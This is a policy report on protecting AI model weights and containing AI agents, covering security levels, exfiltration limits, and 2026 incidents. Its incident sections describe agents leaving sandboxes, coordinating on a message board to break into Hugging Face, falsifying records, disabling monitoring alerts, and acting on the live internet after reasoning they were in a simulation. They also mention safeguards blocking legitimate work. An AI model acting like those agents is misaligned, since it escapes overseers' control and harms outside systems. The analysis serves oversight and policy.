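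Nothing in an unencrypted copy of a model's weights stops a thief from using it, and encryption protects the file only until the thief gets the key. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that such safeguards often reside in the weights themselves, so a thief could remove them and redistribute an unrestricted version. The owner of a stolen warhead may still recover it before it is used, but nearly all the protection for weights has to work before a copy is stolen.

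### RAND's five security levels

RAND proposed a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and defined each by the attacker it should stop. Each level includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Basic encryption, access controls and logs, prompt software updates |
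| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, a log of every sensitive action, tests by outside specialists |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Few storage sites, few people with access, approval by several people for copying, screening of staff |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, weights encrypted even while in use |
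| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, very few trusted suppliers |

RAND claims less for SL5, its highest security level, than for the four levels below it. By its definitions, a system at one of those four levels can "likely" stop its attackers, while an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

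RAND built the scale by interviewing 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listing 38 ways to steal weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. One uses a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Intruders once reached the payment data of the retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning system. Strong protection against one method does not make up for neglecting another. A developer could encrypt its main copy flawlessly and still have the model stolen from a second copy that a researcher left on an ordinary server.

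RAND also calls for independent layers of protection, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others have failed. Testers attack each one separately and treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. Sandia's engineers relied on the same kind of independence when they multiplied the failure rates of two strong links. Eight independent layers are probably hard to find, though. If the same administrators look after four of them, one bribed administrator might open all four.

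The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top state that had made stealing a model its priority. RAND therefore offers the scale as a rough guide rather than a standard, and does not say which level a given model needs.

A government drafting a pledge would have to answer that question, and the answer depends on whom both sides want to stop. Washington and Beijing each already have strong reasons to protect their best models from the other's spies, so a promise to do so would give the rival little. A pledge about one's own safeguards also would not stop either side from trying to steal the other's models. The two governments have a stronger common interest in keeping weights from criminals and terrorists, which is roughly the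 purpose of SL3.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

Keeping fewer copies of the weights is probably the cheapest improvement. At SL2, a developer keeps weights only on servers. In *Security*, a 2025 talk on data centers and model weights, a co-leader of an SL5 task force said that researchers' own machines, including laptops, sometimes still held them. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines it shares with no other organization, and employees cannot simply make another copy.

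The next step is to reduce the number of people who can reach the weights. For SL3, RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with a limit on output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. Some of its specialists wanted to go down to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

Developers can ease this dispute by letting people use weights without being able to read them. A customer sends text and gets text back. A researcher who is adjusting a model can send it inputs, receive the results of its final layer, and send back corrections. The security team has to review each function that users can call for possible abuse, because even one that looks harmless may leak the weights. If a function returned any single weight on request, for instance, someone could call it repeatedly until they had them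 all. For work that needs unrestricted access to the weights, RAND suggests a room with no outside connections, where guards make sure that no storage device goes in or out.

Copying the full weights, for example to set up a new data center, would need the approval of several people, including a senior executive. At least two people would have to approve any change to the code that protects the weights. This is the two-person rule again, with the same risk of rubber-stamping. Many software systems also let an engineer force through an urgent change without a second approval, but RAND insists that security code allow no such bypass.

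Developers also have to watch the people who remain. At SL3, every employee gets a background check, and those with access to weights are screened extensively every six months. Colleagues are a useful source of warnings. According to a Pentagon study that RAND cites, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of the cases in which employees were convicted of taking data out.

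Screening for disloyalty will miss some employees whom a foreign agent could recruit, because the agent doesn't have to reveal who they work for. An agent can tell an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast that a leak would slow it down, or tell one who dislikes secrecy that a leak would inform the public. The employee may believe the story and feel no disloyalty.

Customers can misuse a model without access to its weights, so preventing this requires different controls. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a set of controls meant to prevent its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Separate programs check users' requests and the model's answers, and block a narrow class of dangerous material. Other systems look for users who have found a way around the blocks, and the company uses those cases to train better blocks.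 But the controls run on the developer's servers, so anyone with a stolen copy of the weights could run the model without them.

### Weights that only certain chips can read

Encrypting stored weights is routine, but protecting them while the model runs is harder. To run the model, a computer normally decrypts the weights into memory, where an intruder or administrator who controls the machine can copy them.

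Confidential computing uses hardware to close this gap. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and releases the key only to a processor that has first proved which software it is running. The processor decrypts the weights inside a protected area that other programs on the machine cannot read. Even staff at the cloud company that owns the computer should see only scrambled data. Thieves who copied the stored file would still need the key to use it, much as they would need to unlock a stolen warhead.

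RAND's specialists overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 RAND considered the technology not yet ready for production use. Commercial versions are generally not guaranteed to resist someone who can tamper with the chip itself, and an insider might combine several permitted operations to get data out. *AI Security Priorities* argues for hardware built specifically to protect weights, for uses such as national security where it considers today's protected chips insufficient.

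Stronger security also brings back the problem of locking out the owner. At SL5, RAND would allow no alternative way to recover the encryption keys, because a thief could use it too. A developer that lost its keys could then lose that copy of its model.

### Capping the outgoing data

Because weights are so large, a developer can protect them by limiting how fast data can leave the place where they are stored. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit a second, a thief would need about 2.2 hours to send it out. At 1 megabit a second, it would take about 93 days. RAND gives an example of a much stricter limit, 400 kilobytes an hour, at which the same file would take about 285 years.

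These times are overestimates, because a thief does not need the whole file. A copy that keeps only four bits of each weight can still perform well, and in some models a fraction of the weights may be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND advises developers to assume that a model's effective size is a tenth of its real size or less. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports experiments that shrank models more than sixteenfold with little loss of performance, which supports a wide margin.

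| Limit on outgoing data | Full terabyte | One tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 29 years |

A limit on data output has to cover all accounts combined. RAND suggests that a developer might keep total output below 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, and elsewhere that it might give each approved researcher 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. For a 1-terabyte model, these suggestions conflict. One researcher at that quota would need more than 80 years to take the full file, but 50 accounts could send out 600 gigabytes in a year, or 60 percent of it. An attacker who had taken over the accounts could do this without the researchers' cooperation.

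A public service makes capping harder still, because its purpose is to send out data. If 100,000 customers each receive 100 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, the service sends out 40 megabytes a second, or a terabyte of legitimate text in about seven hours. A cap low enough to stop a thief would shut the service down, so the defender has to tell real answers from weights disguised as answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes to do this by checking the model's output, aiming to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

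A limit that delays a thief for 93 days helps only if someone checks the traffic within that time. Anthropic pairs its bandwidth caps with monitoring, so that its systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. In 2025 it described these caps as preliminary and expected them to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very hard to get the weights out before being noticed. It also found that setting caps forced it to learn where its data was going, which helped it detect and respond to other problems.

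RAND's specialists argued heatedly about caps. Some thought they were extremely useful and need not disrupt legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the arithmetic, the two camps may have had different settings in mind. A strict cap is plausible for an isolated research network, but much less so for a service with millions of users. Caps would also lose their value if developers learned to fit dangerous abilities into much smaller models.

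### What the higher levels cost

Much of the burden falls on research. RAND acknowledges that many existing ways of working break its SL3 rules because they give people full access to the weights. These include those that use popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model. The rules would therefore slow down some people who are trying to make models safer. Security staff would also have to review sensitive actions in advance, which could cause long delays.

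The staff cost money too. RAND's SL3 calls for a team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of headcount, whichever is larger, so a company with 3,000 employees would need 150. At SL5, security comes before keeping the service running. If a fault stopped the isolated system, engineers could not plug in an outside device to diagnose the fault. This is a commercial version of the always/never problem, and a company whose service is down also loses customers to less careful competitors.

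Developers cannot reach SL5, the top security level, quickly through spending alone. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that developers would need help from the national security community to reach it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise warned that security against the most capable states could take many years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers could make some improvements fairly soon if they coordinated, but securing facilities and the hardware supply would probably take years.

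*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the top level into specific requirements. Its web edition contains 43 controls and aims for this level of protection by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff, because developers must plan those years ahead. The project behind the standard has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI developers, chip suppliers and national security officials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

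RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argued that SL5 facilities "can be built today with proven technologies". This is a large change from 2024, but the claim covers purpose-built centers that run already trained models, which RAND recommends for national security and emergency response. Their designers can simplify the system and use one-way data links. A laboratory where hundreds of researchers are still changing a model every day is probably harder to secure.

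### What developers and governments claim

Anthropic made one of the more detailed public claims in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its own ASL-3 standard, though it had not yet determined that the model needed this protection. The company reported more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, restrictions on which software may run on employees' machines, and caps on outgoing data. It aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. This target is close to RAND's SL3, except that Anthropic said it still had to work on more sophisticated insider threats.

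This was the company's own account, and the announcement cited no outside audit. In its fuller report, Anthropic reserved the right to turn the measures off if it later found that a model did not need them. Switching them off might put the government in breach of a pledge worded like Article 1, depending on whether "as it deems necessary" covers the duty to maintain safeguards.

Other developers have told the public less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some had committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. The speaker in *Security* could give only a personal estimate of the levels that leading developers had reached, because nobody had stated them publicly. An outsider who wanted to know whether a country's developers met SL3 would mostly have to rely on the developers' own claims.

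American guidance was still at an early stage in mid-2026. In July, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published an initial draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The draft responds to a request in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary. It analyzes threats and gaps and proposes basic measures, but it is not binding. The program of a workshop that NIST (2026) held the same month included talks on an SL3 standard from RAND, the SL5 project and a framework from NIST's own AI center, so RAND's scale had at least entered the official discussion. Some laws require developers to protect weights, but they are more useful for binding private companies than for choosing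 the controls.

### Leaks, thefts and imitation

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Intruders had breached leading AI companies in other ways, including by getting into Microsoft's email systems.

Weights have leaked, however. In March 2023, a language model that Meta had been sharing with selected researchers appeared online for anyone to download. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a model with performance close to GPT-4's had leaked. RAND counts at least one of these leaks, and arguably both, as the irreversible loss of one of the most capable models of its time. Both apparently came through people the developers had given access to, so better defenses against hackers would not have prevented them.

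The lack of known thefts is weak evidence of good security. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. A developer could also have its weights stolen and never find out, whereas nobody could have overlooked an accidental nuclear explosion of an American weapon.

Locked rooms and encrypted chips do not prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's model. The developer can collect those answers through the same service that ordinary customers use, and so reproduce some of the original model's abilities without needing access to its weights. The useful defenses are limits on how much each account may ask and monitoring for suspicious patterns across many accounts.

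The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Even if that is right, it does not show that anyone stole weights. A pledge against "model theft" that did not define the term would invite a dispute between the two governments over whether distillation is theft or ordinary use of a product on sale.

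### Developers that publish their weights

These measures apply only to developers that want to keep their weights secret. Many Chinese developers, and some American ones, publish theirs. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Moonshot says the model trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but outperforms some leading closed models in certain tasks. RAND leaves such models out of its scheme because guarding one copy of a file is pointless when anyone can download it.

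A pledge to protect weights could therefore bind these developers only between the end of a model's training and its release, or if they decide to withhold the model. Before release, a thief could still get the model early or take a version without the final safeguards. Once published, weights are no longer "under its control", in the language of Article 1. A country whose developers published everything could keep such a pledge almost without effort, while a country with closed models would have to spend heavily to protect them.

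The two governments could reduce this imbalance by extending the pledge to the decision to publish a model's weights. For example, each developer could be required to test a model for dangerous abilities first and withhold it if the results were bad enough. RAND similarly says that this decision should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access. But such a clause would demand much more of a state than securing model weights does, and China in particular might refuse it. The House committees describe open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on Chinese models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees' examples of American companies already using these models include Airbnb and DoorDash.

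Open release also has serious supporters in the United States. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit it. They conceded that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that these models make advanced AI more accessible, let more people find and fix flaws, and give defenders tools to match those of attackers. Hugging Face, for example, used open-weight models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on closed models such as Claude misclassified some of the work as an attack and blocked it.

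The main objection to publishing model weights is that nobody can then supervise the model's use. Users can remove its safeguards, and the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told CBS News that this makes the safeguards "effectively meaningless". Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It could do this partly because it oversaw the system Claude ran on, whereas people using a downloaded model would have had no accounts to ban.

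For most of today's models the companies may well be right, since the models' benefits are visible and many of the feared harms have not occurred. The objection gets stronger as models become more capable, because publication is irreversible. A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later, after more testing. Open release also makes secrecy less useful to other developers. Once a published model can do what a guarded one does, a thief gains little by stealing the guarded one, so even perfect security keeps a closed model's dangerous abilities out of others' hands only until open models catch up.

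## Keeping AI systems from acting without authorization

Encrypted weights and capped networks protect a model from people, but developers also need safeguards against the model itself, because an AI agent can do things that nobody asked it to do. Nuclear engineers never had this problem, because a warhead doesn't act on its own. When one way of finishing its task fails, an agent tries another, so the barrier around it has to withstand repeated and varied attempts to get past it, not just accidents.

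With AI agents, the same event can be both accidental and unauthorized use. Nobody at OpenAI had intended or permitted the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes agents that joined the attack even though they recognized in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. People could argue for a long time about what such a system understood. A drafter would probably do better to define the harm by what the system did and whether anyone with authority had permitted it, because investigators can establish both afterwards.

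AI agents also get far more chances to cause harm. The Pentagon's list has 32 nuclear accidents in about thirty years, whereas OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one set of experiments. If each of 20,000 runs had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, there would be about an 86 percent chance that at least one run found it. At one in a million, the limit Walske set for a warhead in a crash, the chance would still be about 2 percent for that single batch. These figures apply only if the runs are independent. In July they were not, and METR found that agents that pooled their discoveries got further than they could have alone.

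### The safeguards and their purposes

A developer confines an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. But to do useful work, the agent needs tools, such as a way to install software or read web pages, and each tool connects the sandbox to something outside it.

Narrow permissions limit the damage if the sandbox fails. The agent gets only the accounts, files and passwords its task requires, so if it gets out, there should be little it can open or change.

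Human approval is for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending data outside the company. In OpenAI's coding product, a second model can review requests for higher permissions and block them or send them to the user for confirmation. Some such filtering is necessary because a person who receives hundreds of requests a day will soon approve them by habit.

Monitoring programs review an agent's actions and, where they can, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that this works better when a model writes down its intention to cheat. Rewarding or punishing a model for what it writes there could teach it to hide its reasoning, so developers try to avoid doing so. Anthropic found in the spring of 2026 that it had accidentally rewarded or punished this reasoning in a fraction of its training runs.

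The power to halt a run matters when monitoring finds a problem. Rules for internal models extend all these safeguards to systems the developer has not released and may never release.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. To measure their full ability, it ran them without the filters that block such work for customers. An internal research model, trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage, and agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they shared an internal service that supplied software. The agents left messages for each other on this service and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

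OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another. METR counted about 1,200 of them on the message board, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, running code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloading four private code repositories.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 shows how many chances it had to stop them:

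| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued into June |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cyber test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | Took it offline, repaired it, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
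| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a security incident | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to evidence of a link with Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and contacted Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Disclosed the incident publicly |

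OpenAI told the public within about a day of learning what had happened. But this was eight days after the attack ended and eight weeks after one of its teams first saw something wrong. Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion itself. The OpenAI leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the message board in early July or did not grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasized warnings that the company had missed or failed to act on.

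OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system knowing what the attack looked like. The old tools had also raised alarms, but the staff who responded let the test continue in June and restarted testing after two days in July.

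Faulty tests made the behavior much more likely. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent), and some of those may be impossible. They made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

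The two accounts also differ on whether agents managed to tamper with the records. METR found falsified passages, all small, in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two organizations may be describing different records. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts. They did not examine how the company had handled the warnings, so the account of those warnings is OpenAI's own, although it reflects poorly on the company.

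### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own records two days later, on 23 July. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The earliest breach it found dated from April 2026 and had gone undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress who had questioned the company. Casar complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the breaches.

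These models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment, because the outside organization that ran it had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had been relying largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. The company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The sample size matters because, if three runs out of thousands contain a breach, reviewing a random 5 percent of runs will miss all three about 86 percent of the time.

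Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, which was false. In one incident, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if the environment were real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic calls this motivated reasoning, but accepts that the false statement may have contributed. It now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies when the configuration is wrong.

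A fourth case shows the limits of better configuration. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. This time the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so completely sealing the sandbox was not an option. In a later assessment, Anthropic said that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such behavior, including a task with no permitted solution.

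### Government websites and a late shutdown

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education. Others copied information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. All of it was already public. Transluce, which evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

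A smaller incident on 20 September is more useful to a drafter because OpenAI already had a rule for it. Since August, the company had expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. In the September incident, a research model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have been stopped. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

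In July, the agents were on the internet for eleven days before an alert led OpenAI to stop them. Detection had improved greatly by that measure, but the 30-minute rule still failed.

On 21 October OpenAI reported that agents doing coding work had weakened or switched off alerts in the internal system meant to flag misbehavior, according to Vedomosti's *OpenAI начала обучать модели ИИ в офлайн-формате* (2026). Even a monitor that is good at detecting misbehavior is a much weaker safeguard than its designers suppose if an agent can edit it.

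### Pauses and repairs

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model on 25 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the training stage that rewards a model for successful attempts) on models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. After the September incident OpenAI paused again, for 11 days according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and resumed on 1 October.

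OpenAI has slowed releases as well as training. In November it named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of the models it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

Anthropic paused cyber tests of unreleased models by outside testers, and paused its own for a shorter time. It also suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review at the end of August. Since tests resumed, a new program has monitored them for attempts to leave the sandbox. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now isolate their sandboxes by default, check the isolation before every test, have the model try to escape under supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution.

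These pauses delayed the companies' work and cost them money, which is some evidence that they took the problem seriously. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring alone required 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it had done enough. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. That leaves about as much to the company's judgment as the 1971 agreement left to the two governments with the phrase "as it deems necessary."

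The largest lasting change came in October, when OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages and simulated sites, without access to the live internet. Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks earlier, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that cutting data centers off from the internet was worth the burden for a company acting alone, since research teams might have to move into the data centers. His objection is also an argument for a mutual pledge, which would put the same burden on competitors.

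The new barriers may need further changes. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that while preparing them, OpenAI had its own agents attack its research systems and found misconfigurations and previously unknown software flaws. Researchers told Axios after the July attack that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Although more capable agents can help find gaps, they are also better at exploiting any that remain.

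In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every job gets an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Within 35 seconds of somebody cancelling the number, the job can get no further output from any model, even if its own code keeps running. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests.

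That last choice settles the always/never conflict in favor of "never". A false stop in research wastes computing time, which a developer can accept much more easily than an air force can accept a bomb that fails when ordered. The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent test of it. The figure also excludes any time before the instruction to stop arrives. In September, most of the two and a half hours passed before that instruction.

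### Models used only inside the company

A pledge that applied only to released models would not have covered the July attack, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. Such models were not unusual. In August, Anthropic revealed an internal model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

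Internal models may also run with fewer protections. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI repeated the cyber test with the instructions and software that surround its commercial models, and the tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than a hundredfold. The company had left these protections out of the original test because they would have hidden what the model could do. To learn how dangerous a model is, a developer has to test it in its most dangerous form, which is when containment matters most.

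Once employees begin to use a model for everyday work, it may reach the wider internet, staff messages, code and internal systems, so the sandbox provides less protection. OpenAI says that at this stage it relies more on the model's training and on live monitoring.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already covers some unreleased models. If a model under development reaches the framework's highest risk level, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, whether or not it plans to release the model. The word "sufficiently" doesn't specify how far the safeguards must reduce the risk.

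### Yes-or-no duties and duties of degree

Some of these controls can go into a pledge as duties that a party has either met or not. For others, a party can always claim to have done enough. Most controls have a part of each kind:

| Control | Yes-or-no duty | Matter of degree |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | No frontier training run can reach the live internet, directly or through another system | How well the barrier resists an agent that attacks it |
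| Permissions | No agent can change its own limits, its logs or its monitor | Whether its other permissions are narrow enough |
| Human approval | A named person approves every action on a fixed list | How carefully that person looks |
| Monitoring | A monitor covers every run that uses tools, and a person is always on call | What share of dangerous actions it catches |
| Halting | A named person can stop every run within a fixed time | Whether that person acts soon enough |
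| Internal models | The same duties apply from the start of training | Whether the safeguards suit the model's abilities |

Even a yes-or-no duty needs careful wording. In early July OpenAI could truthfully have said that the sandboxes in its cyber test had no direct internet connection, but they had an indirect one through the shared service. Throughout the attack, OpenAI would have complied with a duty that covered only direct connections.

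The word "every" is just as hard to satisfy, because a developer can stop only the runs it knows about. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind the attack, but they later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. A system like Control Room helps because an unregistered job gets no output, so the list of jobs is complete by design. A duty to stop every run could not cover copies of a model whose weights the developer has published.

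A duty to be able to stop every run also does not require anyone to stop one. The on-call staff in June could have ended the test but advised against it. A drafter can deal with this by making the run stop by default at a fixed time after a serious alert, unless a named person has recorded why the alert is false. OpenAI's 30-minute rule comes close, but it relied on people to pause the run, and in September they hesitated. The House panel on nuclear weapons also wanted to reverse the default in 1990, when it asked a weapon's supporters to show that the weapon was safe. Developers would have to accept some needless stops, and "serious" would need a definition that they could not quietly narrow.

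Monitoring is the hardest control to put in yes-or-no terms. A drafter can set numerical requirements, such as how often the monitor checks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI is moving toward checks at most 30 minutes apart on its frontier training runs. For some other activity, OpenAI sends a random 5 percent of what passes the first screening for further review. A party could meet both numbers even if its monitor detected almost no unauthorized actions.

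A more sensitive monitor produces more false alerts for staff to review. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of 20,000 runs, staff must clear 200 false alerts, which takes 100 hours at half an hour each. Tired reviewers then start dismissing real alerts. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed flags on faulty training environments as false positives, which kept some of those environments in use too long.

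Staged escapes would provide a better measure. The developer would plant a known number of simulated breaches among ordinary runs and record how many the monitor caught and how long staff took to stop each one. If the monitor caught all 100 of 100, its true miss rate for breaches of that kind would probably be below 3 percent. The pledge could then set a minimum score, which would make part of "adequate monitoring" measurable. The test would still provide little evidence about escapes unlike any the developer had thought to stage, such as the one involving the message board in July.

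## Wording a pledge and binding developers to it

Washington and Beijing have twice promised that people, not AI, will make certain military decisions. These promises show how much of what two leaders agree on in a meeting can be missing from the written text, if there is one, though neither promise covers frontier developers' safeguards.

### Two promises of human control

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House recorded this in its written account of the meeting. The promise is unusually clear because it covers only a single decision, which in the United States belongs to one person. It also required nothing new of the United States, since the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions.

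The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is broader, but its content is much less certain. The most detailed account comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. Bessent added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

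Bessent's phrases describe different promises. Suppose a general approves an air campaign and software then picks 200 targets over the following week. The general's approval is enough if the promise covers only the launch of a major operation, but a person would have to be involved in choosing each target if it covers "any military decisions". A ban on autonomy in "major military actions" might or might not apply to a single strike, depending on what "major" means. Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the same problem and notes that the administration has not explained how much human involvement would be enough.

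張 (2026), in *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi both favored at least some minimal limits on AI. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, Trump answered that they had not discussed definitions.

Bessent described an agreement on military operations, but the Chinese account does not mention them. The official report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks, and ensure that AI always stays under human control. A separate paragraph lists what both sides agreed, including an action plan for relations between them, but does not mention AI. The Chinese text therefore records a position that Xi put to Trump, not an agreement between them.

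Very little else is in writing. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of the declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Vladimir Putin the same day, which covers United Nations reform, oil products, international courts and nuclear risk, but not AI. On 20 November Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that eight days later neither government had explained how the military promise would work.

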